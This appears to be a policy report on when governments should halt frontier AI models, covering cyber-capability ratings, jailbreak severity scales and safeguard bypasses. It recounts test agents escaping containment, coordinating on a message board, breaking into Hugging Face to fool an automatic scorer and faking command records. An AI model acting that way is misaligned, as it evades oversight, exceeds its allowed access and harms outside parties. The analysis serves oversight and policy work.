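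On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the safeguards were now sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after its first statement. The cyber threshold did not account for all of the delay, because OpenAI had also paused some training after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July.

The Critical rating is open to question. OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat a well-protected browser and operating system, while Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. The difference may be due to effort, since OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours in total, with up to 64 helper agents. Two successes are also weak evidence that Astra can defeat "many" systems, although Irregular did find that it could exploit zero-days in databases and phones. OpenAI was probably right to err on the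 side of caution, especially as the rating was against its commercial interest. But OpenAI's leadership also decided that the safeguards were good enough, which served that interest.

OpenAI released Astra within a month, and Anthropic released Fable 5 two months after announcing Mythos Preview. Both companies blocked the most dangerous uses at release. Neither treated the capability as a reason to keep a hosted model from the public permanently, so their conduct supports delaying release until the safeguards are ready.

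### The argument for a halt

A government that wants to halt a model because of its cyber capability has to show five things:

1. The model can carry out serious attacks largely on its own.
2. Releasing it would put this ability in attackers' hands.
3. Attackers would gain something they do not already have.
4. Defenders cannot adapt in time.
5. A halt would buy time that somebody can use.

If any of these is false, the case for a halt fails or at least needs a different ground.

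The best objection to the claim about capability is that the tests leave out defenders. A model that takes over an unguarded practice network may set off an alarm within minutes on a bank's network. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of the worst disasters. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios include a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system, and defenders would probably resist all of them.

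Many organisations have weak defences, and AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once it had access to their networks. Thousands of such attacks could do great damage even if none were sophisticated. An exploit for a common browser is also dangerous without a long campaign inside a network, because the victim only has to open a malicious file.

The claim about access depends on how the model is deployed. If the model is hosted, safeguards may keep the public from using the capability that evaluators measured with those safeguards switched off. But attackers can find jailbreaks, steal a trusted user's account, or split an attack into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. OpenAI plans for all of these. Even so, a working safeguard at least makes attacks slower and easier to trace.

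An open-weight release lacks even this protection. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, even in ordinary testing. A government therefore has a stronger reason to halt an open-weight release than a hosted service with the same test scores.

### The dispute over marginal risk

The claim that attackers would gain something new is the most contested part of the argument. Critics of halts, including Anthropic in June, reply that attackers can use another model. UK AISI and CAISI likewise note that the ability to complete The Last Ones is no longer limited to a small set of models. Four closed models had completed it before Kimi K3 did. A halt in these conditions takes the model away from law-abiding users, including defenders, while criminals switch to another.

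Supporters of halts reply that a substitute must be as capable as the halted model, and that passing the same test once does not show that it is. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the best American model in seven. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. Kimi K3 would therefore mainly be slower and more expensive to use against an undefended network, but on a defended network each failed attempt would give the defenders a chance to notice.

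The gap in exploit-writing is harder to close with repeated attempts. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. Attackers who had only Kimi K3 would have gained a lot from the leading models. A regulator should therefore compare models on the specific tasks that make an attack dangerous, because an overall score or a single shared success can hide a large difference.

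If a regulator compares each new model only with the one before, the baseline can rise quickly, as results on The Last Ones show. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 by July. A regulator who tolerated any gain of up to seven steps would have approved all of these models, even though in five months they went from getting halfway through the simulated attack to usually coming close to finishing it. Risk could increase gradually in the same way, although steps in a simulation don't measure harm.

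Competition makes this worse. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the company policies they reviewed measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. The first company to release a dangerous capability takes the blame, and every later company can say that its own model adds little risk. By this measure, GPT-5.5 reduced the marginal risk of Mythos Preview, even though it made no one safer.

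A regulator could instead fix the baseline, for example by comparing every model with the tools available at the start of 2025. This would prevent upward creep, but the baseline would soon be out of date, and the regulator would end up blocking hosted models weaker than those anyone could download. A fixed capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level, has the same weakness once an open-weight model crosses it.

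The dispute is easier to resolve if the regulator asks separately whether halting this particular model would prevent attacks and whether the total risk from all models at that level is acceptable. Marginal risk is the right measure for the first question, but it does not settle the second. If the total risk is too high and halting one model would not reduce it, the regulator should deal with all comparable models together or focus on defences. It should also add up the increases in risk it has allowed over a year, because several small increases can amount to a large one.

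### Defenders and time

The most practical objection to a halt is that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, argues that AI can help a great deal with cyberdefence. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and patches for the flaws it had found. Defenders often need a proof-of-concept exploit to decide which flaw to repair first, so the 2.4% completion rate for these exploits shows how much defenders lose under strict safeguards.

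After a flaw is found, someone has to write and test a patch, and then every user has to install it. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Faster discovery will help defenders in the long run, but for the first weeks or months it may reveal flaws more quickly than organisations can repair them.

The Frontier Model Forum also argues that recent models follow a longstanding trend, which would mean that defenders had adequate warning. AISI's measurements only partly support this. Rapid progress was predictable, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend.

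Staged release addresses much of the defenders' objection, though it helps small companies and volunteer programmers less, because they are unlikely to be among the first users. The objection is strongest against a complete shutdown like the one in June, which cut off even the Glasswing partners.

How much time a halt can gain depends on how quickly other developers catch up. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, released in June, about level with Opus 4.6, released in February, which is consistent with a four-month gap. AISI cautions that its finding does not show whether open-weight models will match closed models' more recent jumps as quickly. But GLM-5.3's lead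 on CyberGym suggests that the gap may already have closed at finding known flaws.

Halting a single leading model therefore delays attackers by roughly four to seven months at most, and rival closed models may cut that to weeks. That is enough time to repair a safeguard or let defenders patch the worst flaws, but not to rebuild a country's digital infrastructure. A halt on this ground makes sense if it is short and the government has named the work to be done in the meantime. An open-ended halt becomes less useful every month, because attackers gain access to better substitutes while defenders still don't have the halted model.

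### Biological weapons

The argument applies only partly to biological weapons, because the claim about capability is harder to prove than it is for cyberattacks. Evaluators can watch an exploit run, but they cannot let a model make a pathogen, so they rely on indirect tests. Someone would also still have to do the laboratory work. OpenAI rates Astra High for biology, meaning it might give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Astra scored 56% on questions about faulty virology experiments, while OpenAI puts a strong expert's score at 31%. It stayed below OpenAI's provisional thresholds on all four current tests for the Critical level, which covers helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat.

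The claim that defenders cannot adapt in time is easier to prove for biological threats than for cyberattacks. A software company can sometimes issue a patch within days, whereas Anthropic points out that disease surveillance and medical stockpiles take years to build. A halt of a few months would add little to these defenses, but it could give a developer time to improve the safeguards on a hosted model. The case is strongest for stopping the release of open weights, because nobody could withdraw them while those defenses were being built.

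## Broken safeguards as a ground for halting

A government can also allow a dangerous model on the market while its safeguards work, and halt it when they fail. Sacks gave this kind of reason for the June order when he pointed to a jailbreak. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes companies' own safety policies as requiring extra safeguards for a model that could enable serious harm without them. If those safeguards stop working, the developer loses its justification for releasing the model.

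Safeguards usually fail only in part, so a government needs a way to tell how badly they have failed. Officials should assume that a serious bypass gives an attacker close to the full abilities of the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. The weaker models lost some of their ability when jailbroken, but Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Most of these jailbreaks would not have got past the classifiers Anthropic now uses, and the tests did not cover cyberattacks.

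### Layers and the safety margin

Anthropic and OpenAI both layer refusals, classifiers and monitoring, an approach they call defense in depth. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their failures were independent, one harmful request in a thousand would get through all three. More would probably get through in practice, because a request that gets past one layer is more likely than most to get past the next. But a flaw in one layer does not mean the whole system has failed.

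Anthropic published a list in July of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Examples are ransomware, other malicious software, and sabotage of power or water systems.
- High-risk dual uses are part of a security professional's job but look the same as an attack. They include writing exploits, moving through a network, and finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find.
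- Low-risk dual uses lean towards defence, such as finding flaws that existing tools already find.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and reading system logs.

The classifiers are supposed to block everything in the first two categories. They also block a large share of the third and, by mistake, some of the fourth. These extra refusals form a safety margin, so someone can get past a safeguard without reaching anything in the first two categories. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

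Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on both sides of the trade-off in setting this margin. The index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would be very safe but useless.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes three grades of jailbreak by how far they get past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak stays within the safety margin or, at worst, reaches ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak might unlock exploits for a single type of flaw while the model still refuses everything else. A universal jailbreak unlocks the whole class of exploits.

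A jailbreak's breadth matters because most serious attacks have many steps. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies on attempts to break leading models, defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user carry out a harmful process needing many exchanges with the model. Someone with a narrow jailbreak has to do the steps it doesn't cover without help.

Whether a jailbreak counts as minor or narrow harmful depends partly on other companies' models, so nobody can grade one from the transcript alone. Anthropic lists finding a software flaw as low-risk if widely available models can find it, and high-risk if they cannot. The same answer from Fable 5 could therefore count as a narrow harmful jailbreak in June and a minor one in September, if a competitor released a model in between that could find the same flaw.

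### The proposed severity scale

Anthropic's three grades are too coarse to tell officials how quickly to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, the company has been drafting a finer scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that its model is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard way to rate ordinary software flaws. The draft has four criteria:

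- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth: how many different targets and tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
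- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published one gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. The assessor may also raise the final level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to block the technique, but may never lower it.

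Anthropic illustrates the first exception with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to find it that month would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to build marginal risk into the scale, but it also introduces the problem of a rising baseline.

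The scale is still a proposal. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by November the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a similar rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are similar enough to Anthropic's to suggest that the industry is settling on one approach. Governments have not adopted it as a test for halting deployment.

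0DIN, which rewards researchers for reporting jailbreaks, has a rival scale. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores each technique from 0 to 10. Forty percent of the score depends on how many developers and models the technique affects, 30% on how many subjects it works for, and 30% on how dangerous the output is. Suppose 0DIN tests ten models from five developers. A technique that completely defeats the safeguards of the most capable model but fails on the others would score about 6.7. A technique that worked on all ten for every subject, but produced output only half as dangerous, would score 8.5. This ranking is useful for tracking weaknesses across the industry, but it would mislead a government deciding whether to halt one unusually capable model.

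Other projects grade how well models resist jailbreaks instead of grading individual jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares how eight open-weight systems answer the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. A regulator can use this comparison to see which developers have weak safeguards, but not to decide whether a newly reported jailbreak is an emergency.

### Scoring the June report

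There is only enough public information about Amazon's finding to score it in part. Two weeks after the order, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the severity was still contested. The four criteria help show where people disagree.

Anthropic's comparison tests suggest a score of zero for capability gain, because weaker models reproduced everything in the report. Scoring would then stop, and the finding would be rated CJS-0. But the tests don't rule out that the technique would also have let a user find flaws that no other public model could find. If so, the score would be well above zero.

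The jailbreak had some breadth, because the model identified several flaws, though it wrote an exploit for only one. It is not publicly known whether the technique would have worked for other kinds of task. The NSA reportedly concluded that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, which sounds much closer to a universal jailbreak than to the minor one Anthropic describes.

Ease of weaponization looks low to middling, since the researchers were specialists and, by Moussouris's account, still had to do several steps by hand.

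The technique's discoverability is hard to judge. Amazon reported it privately, which suggests a low score. However, CNAS describes reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model within days of its release. If they all found the same technique independently, a criminal could probably have found it too. If they found different techniques, each might score low, but together they would suggest that the safeguards had many small weaknesses.

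The finding was either CJS-0 or considerably worse, depending almost entirely on capability gain. Testers could have settled this by running the technique on unpublished flaws that only a model of this class can find. Anthropic drafted the scale just after losing its two best models over this report, and it has a strong interest in a rule that stops the scoring at zero. The rule is still right, but someone other than the developer should assign the first score.

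A universal jailbreak would be much easier to score. Suppose someone posts a technique online that gets a model as capable as Fable 5 to write exploits, move through networks and hide its tracks, usually on the first try. The technique would score at or near the top on all four criteria and rate CJS-4. If a government laboratory instead found the same technique after months of work and told only the developer, capability gain and breadth would stay the same, but discoverability would drop to 0, and the level might drop with it. The safeguards are equally broken in both cases, but in the second the developer has time to repair them, provided nobody else finds the technique first.

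### A halt for any bypass

The simplest rule would be to halt a model whenever someone demonstrates a bypass of its safeguards. This would help because officials wouldn't have to make a quick judgment about severity, and because a small weakness may be a sign of larger ones.

People have found ways around the safeguards of practically every model they have seriously tested. Davies reported that attackers had succeeded against every system tested, though the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were hardly more resistant, so developers can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

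Recent safeguards are stronger but still imperfect. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single attempt breaks the chemical weapons safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra, or 12 on Gemini. Monitoring might catch someone who tried that often, and one forbidden answer falls far short of what is needed to build a weapon. But a rule that treated any bypass as grounds for halting would require the government to halt both models.

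Such a rule would also disregard differences between developers that a government ought to care about. In July, the safety non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports many universal jailbreaks for those two models and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

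These results are good evidence that some safeguards are much stronger than others, but weaker evidence that the strong ones are sound. The same researchers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although AISI had already developed one for that model's cyber protections in six hours. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw before the researchers' test, or AISI may have searched better. Fable 5's result also came out after Anthropic had installed its new classifier, so it may not apply to the version that the government halted in June.

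If any bypass led to a halt, developers would also have an incentive to narrow their safety margins, which would let more real attacks through. A developer with a wide margin blocks many harmless requests, and getting any of them through counts as a bypass, whereas a developer that permits those requests has no safeguard there to bypass.

An automatic halt would also give companies less reason to invite reports of jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer researchers any concrete way to report them. Gleave also complains that developers dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks and set their own timetable for repairs, which is a good reason to give someone outside the company a say in grading severity. An automatic halt would make these disputes worse, because developers would have a strong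 incentive to contest even trivial findings. A demonstrated bypass should therefore start an investigation, and the decision to halt should depend on the results.

### A halt only for a universal bypass

At the other extreme, a government could halt deployment only over universal jailbreaks. Under this rule, it would not have halted Fable 5, if Anthropic's description of the bypass is accurate. The rule would also focus the government on the failures that help the most attackers.

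But breadth is only a proxy for harm. A jailbreak that works only for finding one unknown flaw in software that most banks and hospitals run would score 0 for breadth, yet it might be all an attacker needs. Log4Shell was that kind of flaw when it was new. A narrow jailbreak could be even more dangerous in biology, because a group that has mastered every stage but one of making a pathogen needs help only with that stage.

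Under Anthropic's draft, a single output can justify a higher level if it is severe enough, even when the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. One of the company's examples is a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software. This exception leaves the most serious cases to someone's discretion, but it is necessary because the criteria are added together, and low scores for breadth, ease and discoverability would otherwise offset a very high score for capability gain.

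A halt might still be the wrong response to a narrow but grave failure. Taking the model offline does nothing about an exploit that has already leaked, which the software's maker has to patch. It helps only if other users could get past the safeguards the same way before the AI developer blocks the method.

A better rule would be based on the harm attackers could do before a repair is ready. That depends on how much the bypass gives each attacker, how many attackers can use it, and for how long. Ten attackers with two days make 20 attacker-days, while a thousand attackers with two weeks make 14,000. A narrow jailbreak in the second situation may justify a suspension, even though a universal one in the first may need only an urgent repair. Officials would often estimate these numbers badly, but even rough estimates would bear directly on the harm.

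### Repair, restriction or recall

A developer should fix a minor jailbreak through routine classifier updates, or even leave it unfixed. Repairs can cause more false alarms, as they did after Fable 5's return. If the bypass gives attackers nothing new, a repair that makes the model worse for every programmer may do more harm than the bypass.

A narrow harmful jailbreak usually calls for restricting the capability it unlocks. Anthropic was already sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so it could have sent a whole category of security work there until a proper repair was ready and left the rest of Fable 5 running. The strength of a model's safeguards can vary by subject. For example, expert-guided searches had found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.5's predecessor. Grok 4.5 showed none of these, but it was no better in the other four subjects that *AI Security Leaderboard* covers.

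However, restriction depends on a classifier to recognise the requests the developer wants to divert, and the jailbreak may work precisely because the classifier misses them. If testers can still get the dangerous output after the restriction is in place, and the potential harm is grave, the developer should suspend public access.

The case for immediately suspending the public version of a model is clearest when attackers already have a universal jailbreak and the model offers them much more than other tools do. Vetted users can keep a version that never had the safeguards, because their access depends on who they are. The developer's own plans may not include suspension. Anthropic has promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, and immediate "preliminary mitigations" for the most severe ones. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that someone is already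 using to devastate power grids or banks, and a halt at that point would be late.

Even then, a permanent recall would rarely make sense for a hosted model, because the developer can repair the safeguards and any replacement will have weaknesses too. The government should let the model return once outside testers have failed to make the known technique or close variants of it work again, and once a new technique would be reasonably hard to find. FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards consists entirely of defences that at least some developers already use. A developer could meet a condition of that kind, whereas officials in June were reportedly asking for guardrails that nobody could bypass.

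## Loss of control as a ground for halting, and the question of internal use

Safeguards against misuse offer less protection if a model does damage that nobody asked for. Officials could treat this failure, called loss of control, as a separate ground for halting. It has already happened on a small scale, but mostly inside AI companies, where a power to halt public releases would not apply.

### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

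Loss of control requires both that a model acts against the intentions of its developer or operator and that they cannot reliably stop or correct it. It differs from misuse, in which a person directs the model towards harm, for example by getting it to write ransomware. It also differs from an ordinary malfunction, in which the model does its task badly, perhaps by deleting the wrong file, but its operator can switch it off and correct the fault.

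The remedies also differ. A company can close a criminal's account or fix a bug, but if it has lost control of a model, it may be unable to rely on a correction, or even on the logs of what the model did. The categories can overlap, as when a criminal releases an agent that then attacks targets the criminal never chose.

Legislators have tried to define this kind of event in two ways. California's law on frontier AI (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, has almost the same definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered incident", which includes a "loss-of-control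 scenario".

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | AI Kill Switch bill |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No definition; counts only if it causes death or bodily injury | A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend; no injury needed |
| Large-scale harm | Harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage |
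| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this materially increases catastrophic risk | A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism |
| Shutdown | Not listed separately | Interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down |
| Model weights | Theft or tampering that causes death or bodily injury | A model gains unauthorised access to its own weights |
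| Tests | Excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it | Excludes anything that happens in red-teaming or other structured testing |

The state definition suits a reporting duty better than a halt, because loss of control counts only after someone has been hurt. The bill's definition is so broad that, read literally, it would let the government act against almost any frontier model. Models often find unintended ways to score well on a task, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2026 technical report that all current frontier language models do this. A coding agent that disabled a failing check to finish its work would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal.

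A workable ground for halting would need both parts of the definition of loss of control: serious unintended conduct by the system, and evidence that the developer failed to notice, stop or correct it. It should not require that someone has already been injured.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case began as a routine test in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

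Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent groups, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

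OpenAI's report describes warnings going back two months:

- May: agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service that supplied them with software. By May 26 some had reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this around the same time.
- June 27: a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
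- July 4 to 7: the agents' activity overwhelmed the service. OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator access to it, rebuilt it, and resumed testing.
- July 8 to 13: agents got back onto the internet, found leaked passwords and access keys, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They copied four private code repositories.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
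- July 19 and 20: after another internal alert, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and stopped the evaluations. It told the public on July 21.
- July 25: OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined at the busiest time. They classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' work.

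Many of the tasks were probably impossible. By OpenAI's count, 22% had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had in fact worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for a way around it.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues found a handful that considered alerting a human and none that tried. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked records of commands while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only weak signs that agents tried to deceive people.

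The message counts are more reliable than the account of motives. The investigators could not question the research model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the company's response.

OpenAI lost control of these agents for about 12 days. It did not realise this at first, but it stopped the evaluations soon after it understood what had happened. By July 13, Hugging Face had locked out the remaining attackers on its own. The failure was partly an ordinary misjudgement, since staff had seen an earlier form of the behaviour in June and let the run continue.

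An order that named only the first model might not have been enough either, because it would not have covered agents running on a different internal model. On July 19, such agents found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

### Other escapes and the September pause

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The problem is therefore not limited to one company's test environment.

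An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Even with full legal power to order a halt, Australian officials would not have known they had a reason to use it for about three months.

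In September, another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. This happened less than a month after OpenAI published a detailed plan for tighter containment. That plan still allowed some research jobs to fetch live web pages with case-by-case approval. Frontier training now has no live internet access.

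OpenAI's 11-day pause is evidence that a company can stop its most advanced work when it is worried enough. It is weaker evidence that companies will do so whenever they should, because OpenAI made the decision after two months of public scrutiny.

### The gap in a power over releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 around July 9 after holding it back at the American government's request, according to press reports cited by Perez. By then the agents in OpenAI's test were already on the internet. Most of those agents ran on a model that was never up for release, so a review of releases would not have covered it.

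California's definition of "deploy" has the same limit. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, and access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. The reporting duty is wider and can cover internal use. But Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's emergency services office, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

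LawAI, a legal research institute, finds it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the state reporting laws. No one has reported deaths, injuries or damage approaching $1 billion, so deception is the only category that might fit. The agents falsified records, but they did so to fool an automatic scorer, which may not be part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". Someone would also have to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk.

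The Kill Switch bill might have missed the incident as well. Its printed text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters probably did not have this case in mind. The bill excludes anything that happens in "structured testing". A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the agents were still working on their assigned tasks. The bill also applies to companies that offer "such technology" to third parties, and a court would have to decide whether it covers a purely internal model if the company sells other models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers see a similar gap in the EU AI Act's research exemption.

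### The case for counting internal use

Access by staff can be as broad as a limited release. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to a group of selected organisations was a deployment. A large developer that gives a model to several thousand employees may be giving access to as many people, and any of those employees could misuse the model or have an account stolen.

Models used internally may also have weaker safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that its research work often lacks the safeguards it puts on products. In its experiments after the July incident, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym. If that result holds up, the same model can be far more dangerous inside the company than in a product.

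Companies use unreleased models to write code and do research, including work on the next model. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the July model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. A model that cheats could pass on that tendency if it helped to train its successor, or could weaken the software that monitors both models. A halt on public release would not stop this internal use. California's SB 53 addresses part of this risk by requiring large developers to assess whether models used internally could get around oversight.

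The best reason to count internal use as deployment is that a system can escape and endanger people who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in OpenAI's test. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will solve this.

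In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees disagreed about whether the problem was fixable or training should stop, and were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, a government that could halt only releases would be unable to halt the most capable models.

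### The case against, and a possible boundary

Details of an unreleased model are valuable to competitors and foreign spies, and every official who learns them could leak them. OpenAI removed some information about the research model's training from the METR and Redwood report to protect its intellectual property. Legislators can reduce the risk of leaks, as California did by restricting access to reports on internal use and exempting them from public records requests.

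Fear of a halt could also make companies less candid about loss of control, just as it could discourage them from reporting jailbreaks. OpenAI itself disclosed the July incident and gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It might have shared less if an official could have used the transcripts to shut down its research.

Restricting internal use could seriously hamper research. Developers have to run a model to find out what it can do, and for some tests they have to turn off its safeguards. If every experiment needed permission, they might test less, or take weeks longer to learn that a model was dangerous. A halt could also interrupt work on containment and monitoring, some of which requires using the model.

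To enforce a power over internal use, a government would probably need its own staff inside laboratories, or evaluators who report to it. Officials could abuse that position to favour one company or punish another, and the suspicions about the June order make this worry hard to dismiss. The companies have accepted part of the idea. Perez recounts that in September Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside laboratories, and the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal that day. But evaluators who find a problem may have no authority to make the company stop.

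OpenAI and Anthropic both treat internal use as potentially harmful. Anthropic told Axios in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and has asked California to toughen SB 53. But companies can support reviews and reporting without wanting a government to be able to stop their research.

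The American government has already restricted internal use once, at least in part, when its June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers.

The case for giving a government some power over internal use is stronger than the case against it, provided that the power doesn't cover sealed research. A government could count a model as deployed once it does real work for the company, such as changing production code or running experiments, or once it can reach outside systems. A capability test in a sealed environment would need no permission, but the government's power would apply to the model if agents escaped from the test.

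This boundary would depend on what the model can reach, not on the company's plans for it, which are a poor guide. In July, OpenAI called the more capable of the two models a "pre-release model" in a statement quoted by KQED. In August, it called the main model a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Both descriptions may have been sincere, but if the power to halt had covered only models intended for release, whether it applied would have depended on which description an official believed.

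### Conduct seen only in tests

OpenAI describes the July incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long running times and messages between agents. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". Both descriptions can be right, because unusual conditions will recur if a company runs enough agents.

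Even a hundredfold reduction in bad behaviour may not be enough for a widely used service. Suppose that 2% of agents try to break into outside systems during a test, and that the product's safeguards cut this to one in 5,000. A service that ran a million agents a day on similar tasks would still produce about 200 attempts daily. Most customers' tasks are nothing like ExploitGym, and monitoring would catch some of the attempts, so the true number could be far lower. Officials would need realistic test results to know how much lower.

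Governments should be careful with evidence from tests, because testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and a halt each time they succeeded would discourage testing. The Kill Switch bill avoids this by excluding all structured testing, but that is too broad, because it could protect a company whose agents harmed outsiders during a test. SB 53's exclusion is better because it covers only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI designed its test to see whether agents could exploit a given program, not to get them to attack another company.

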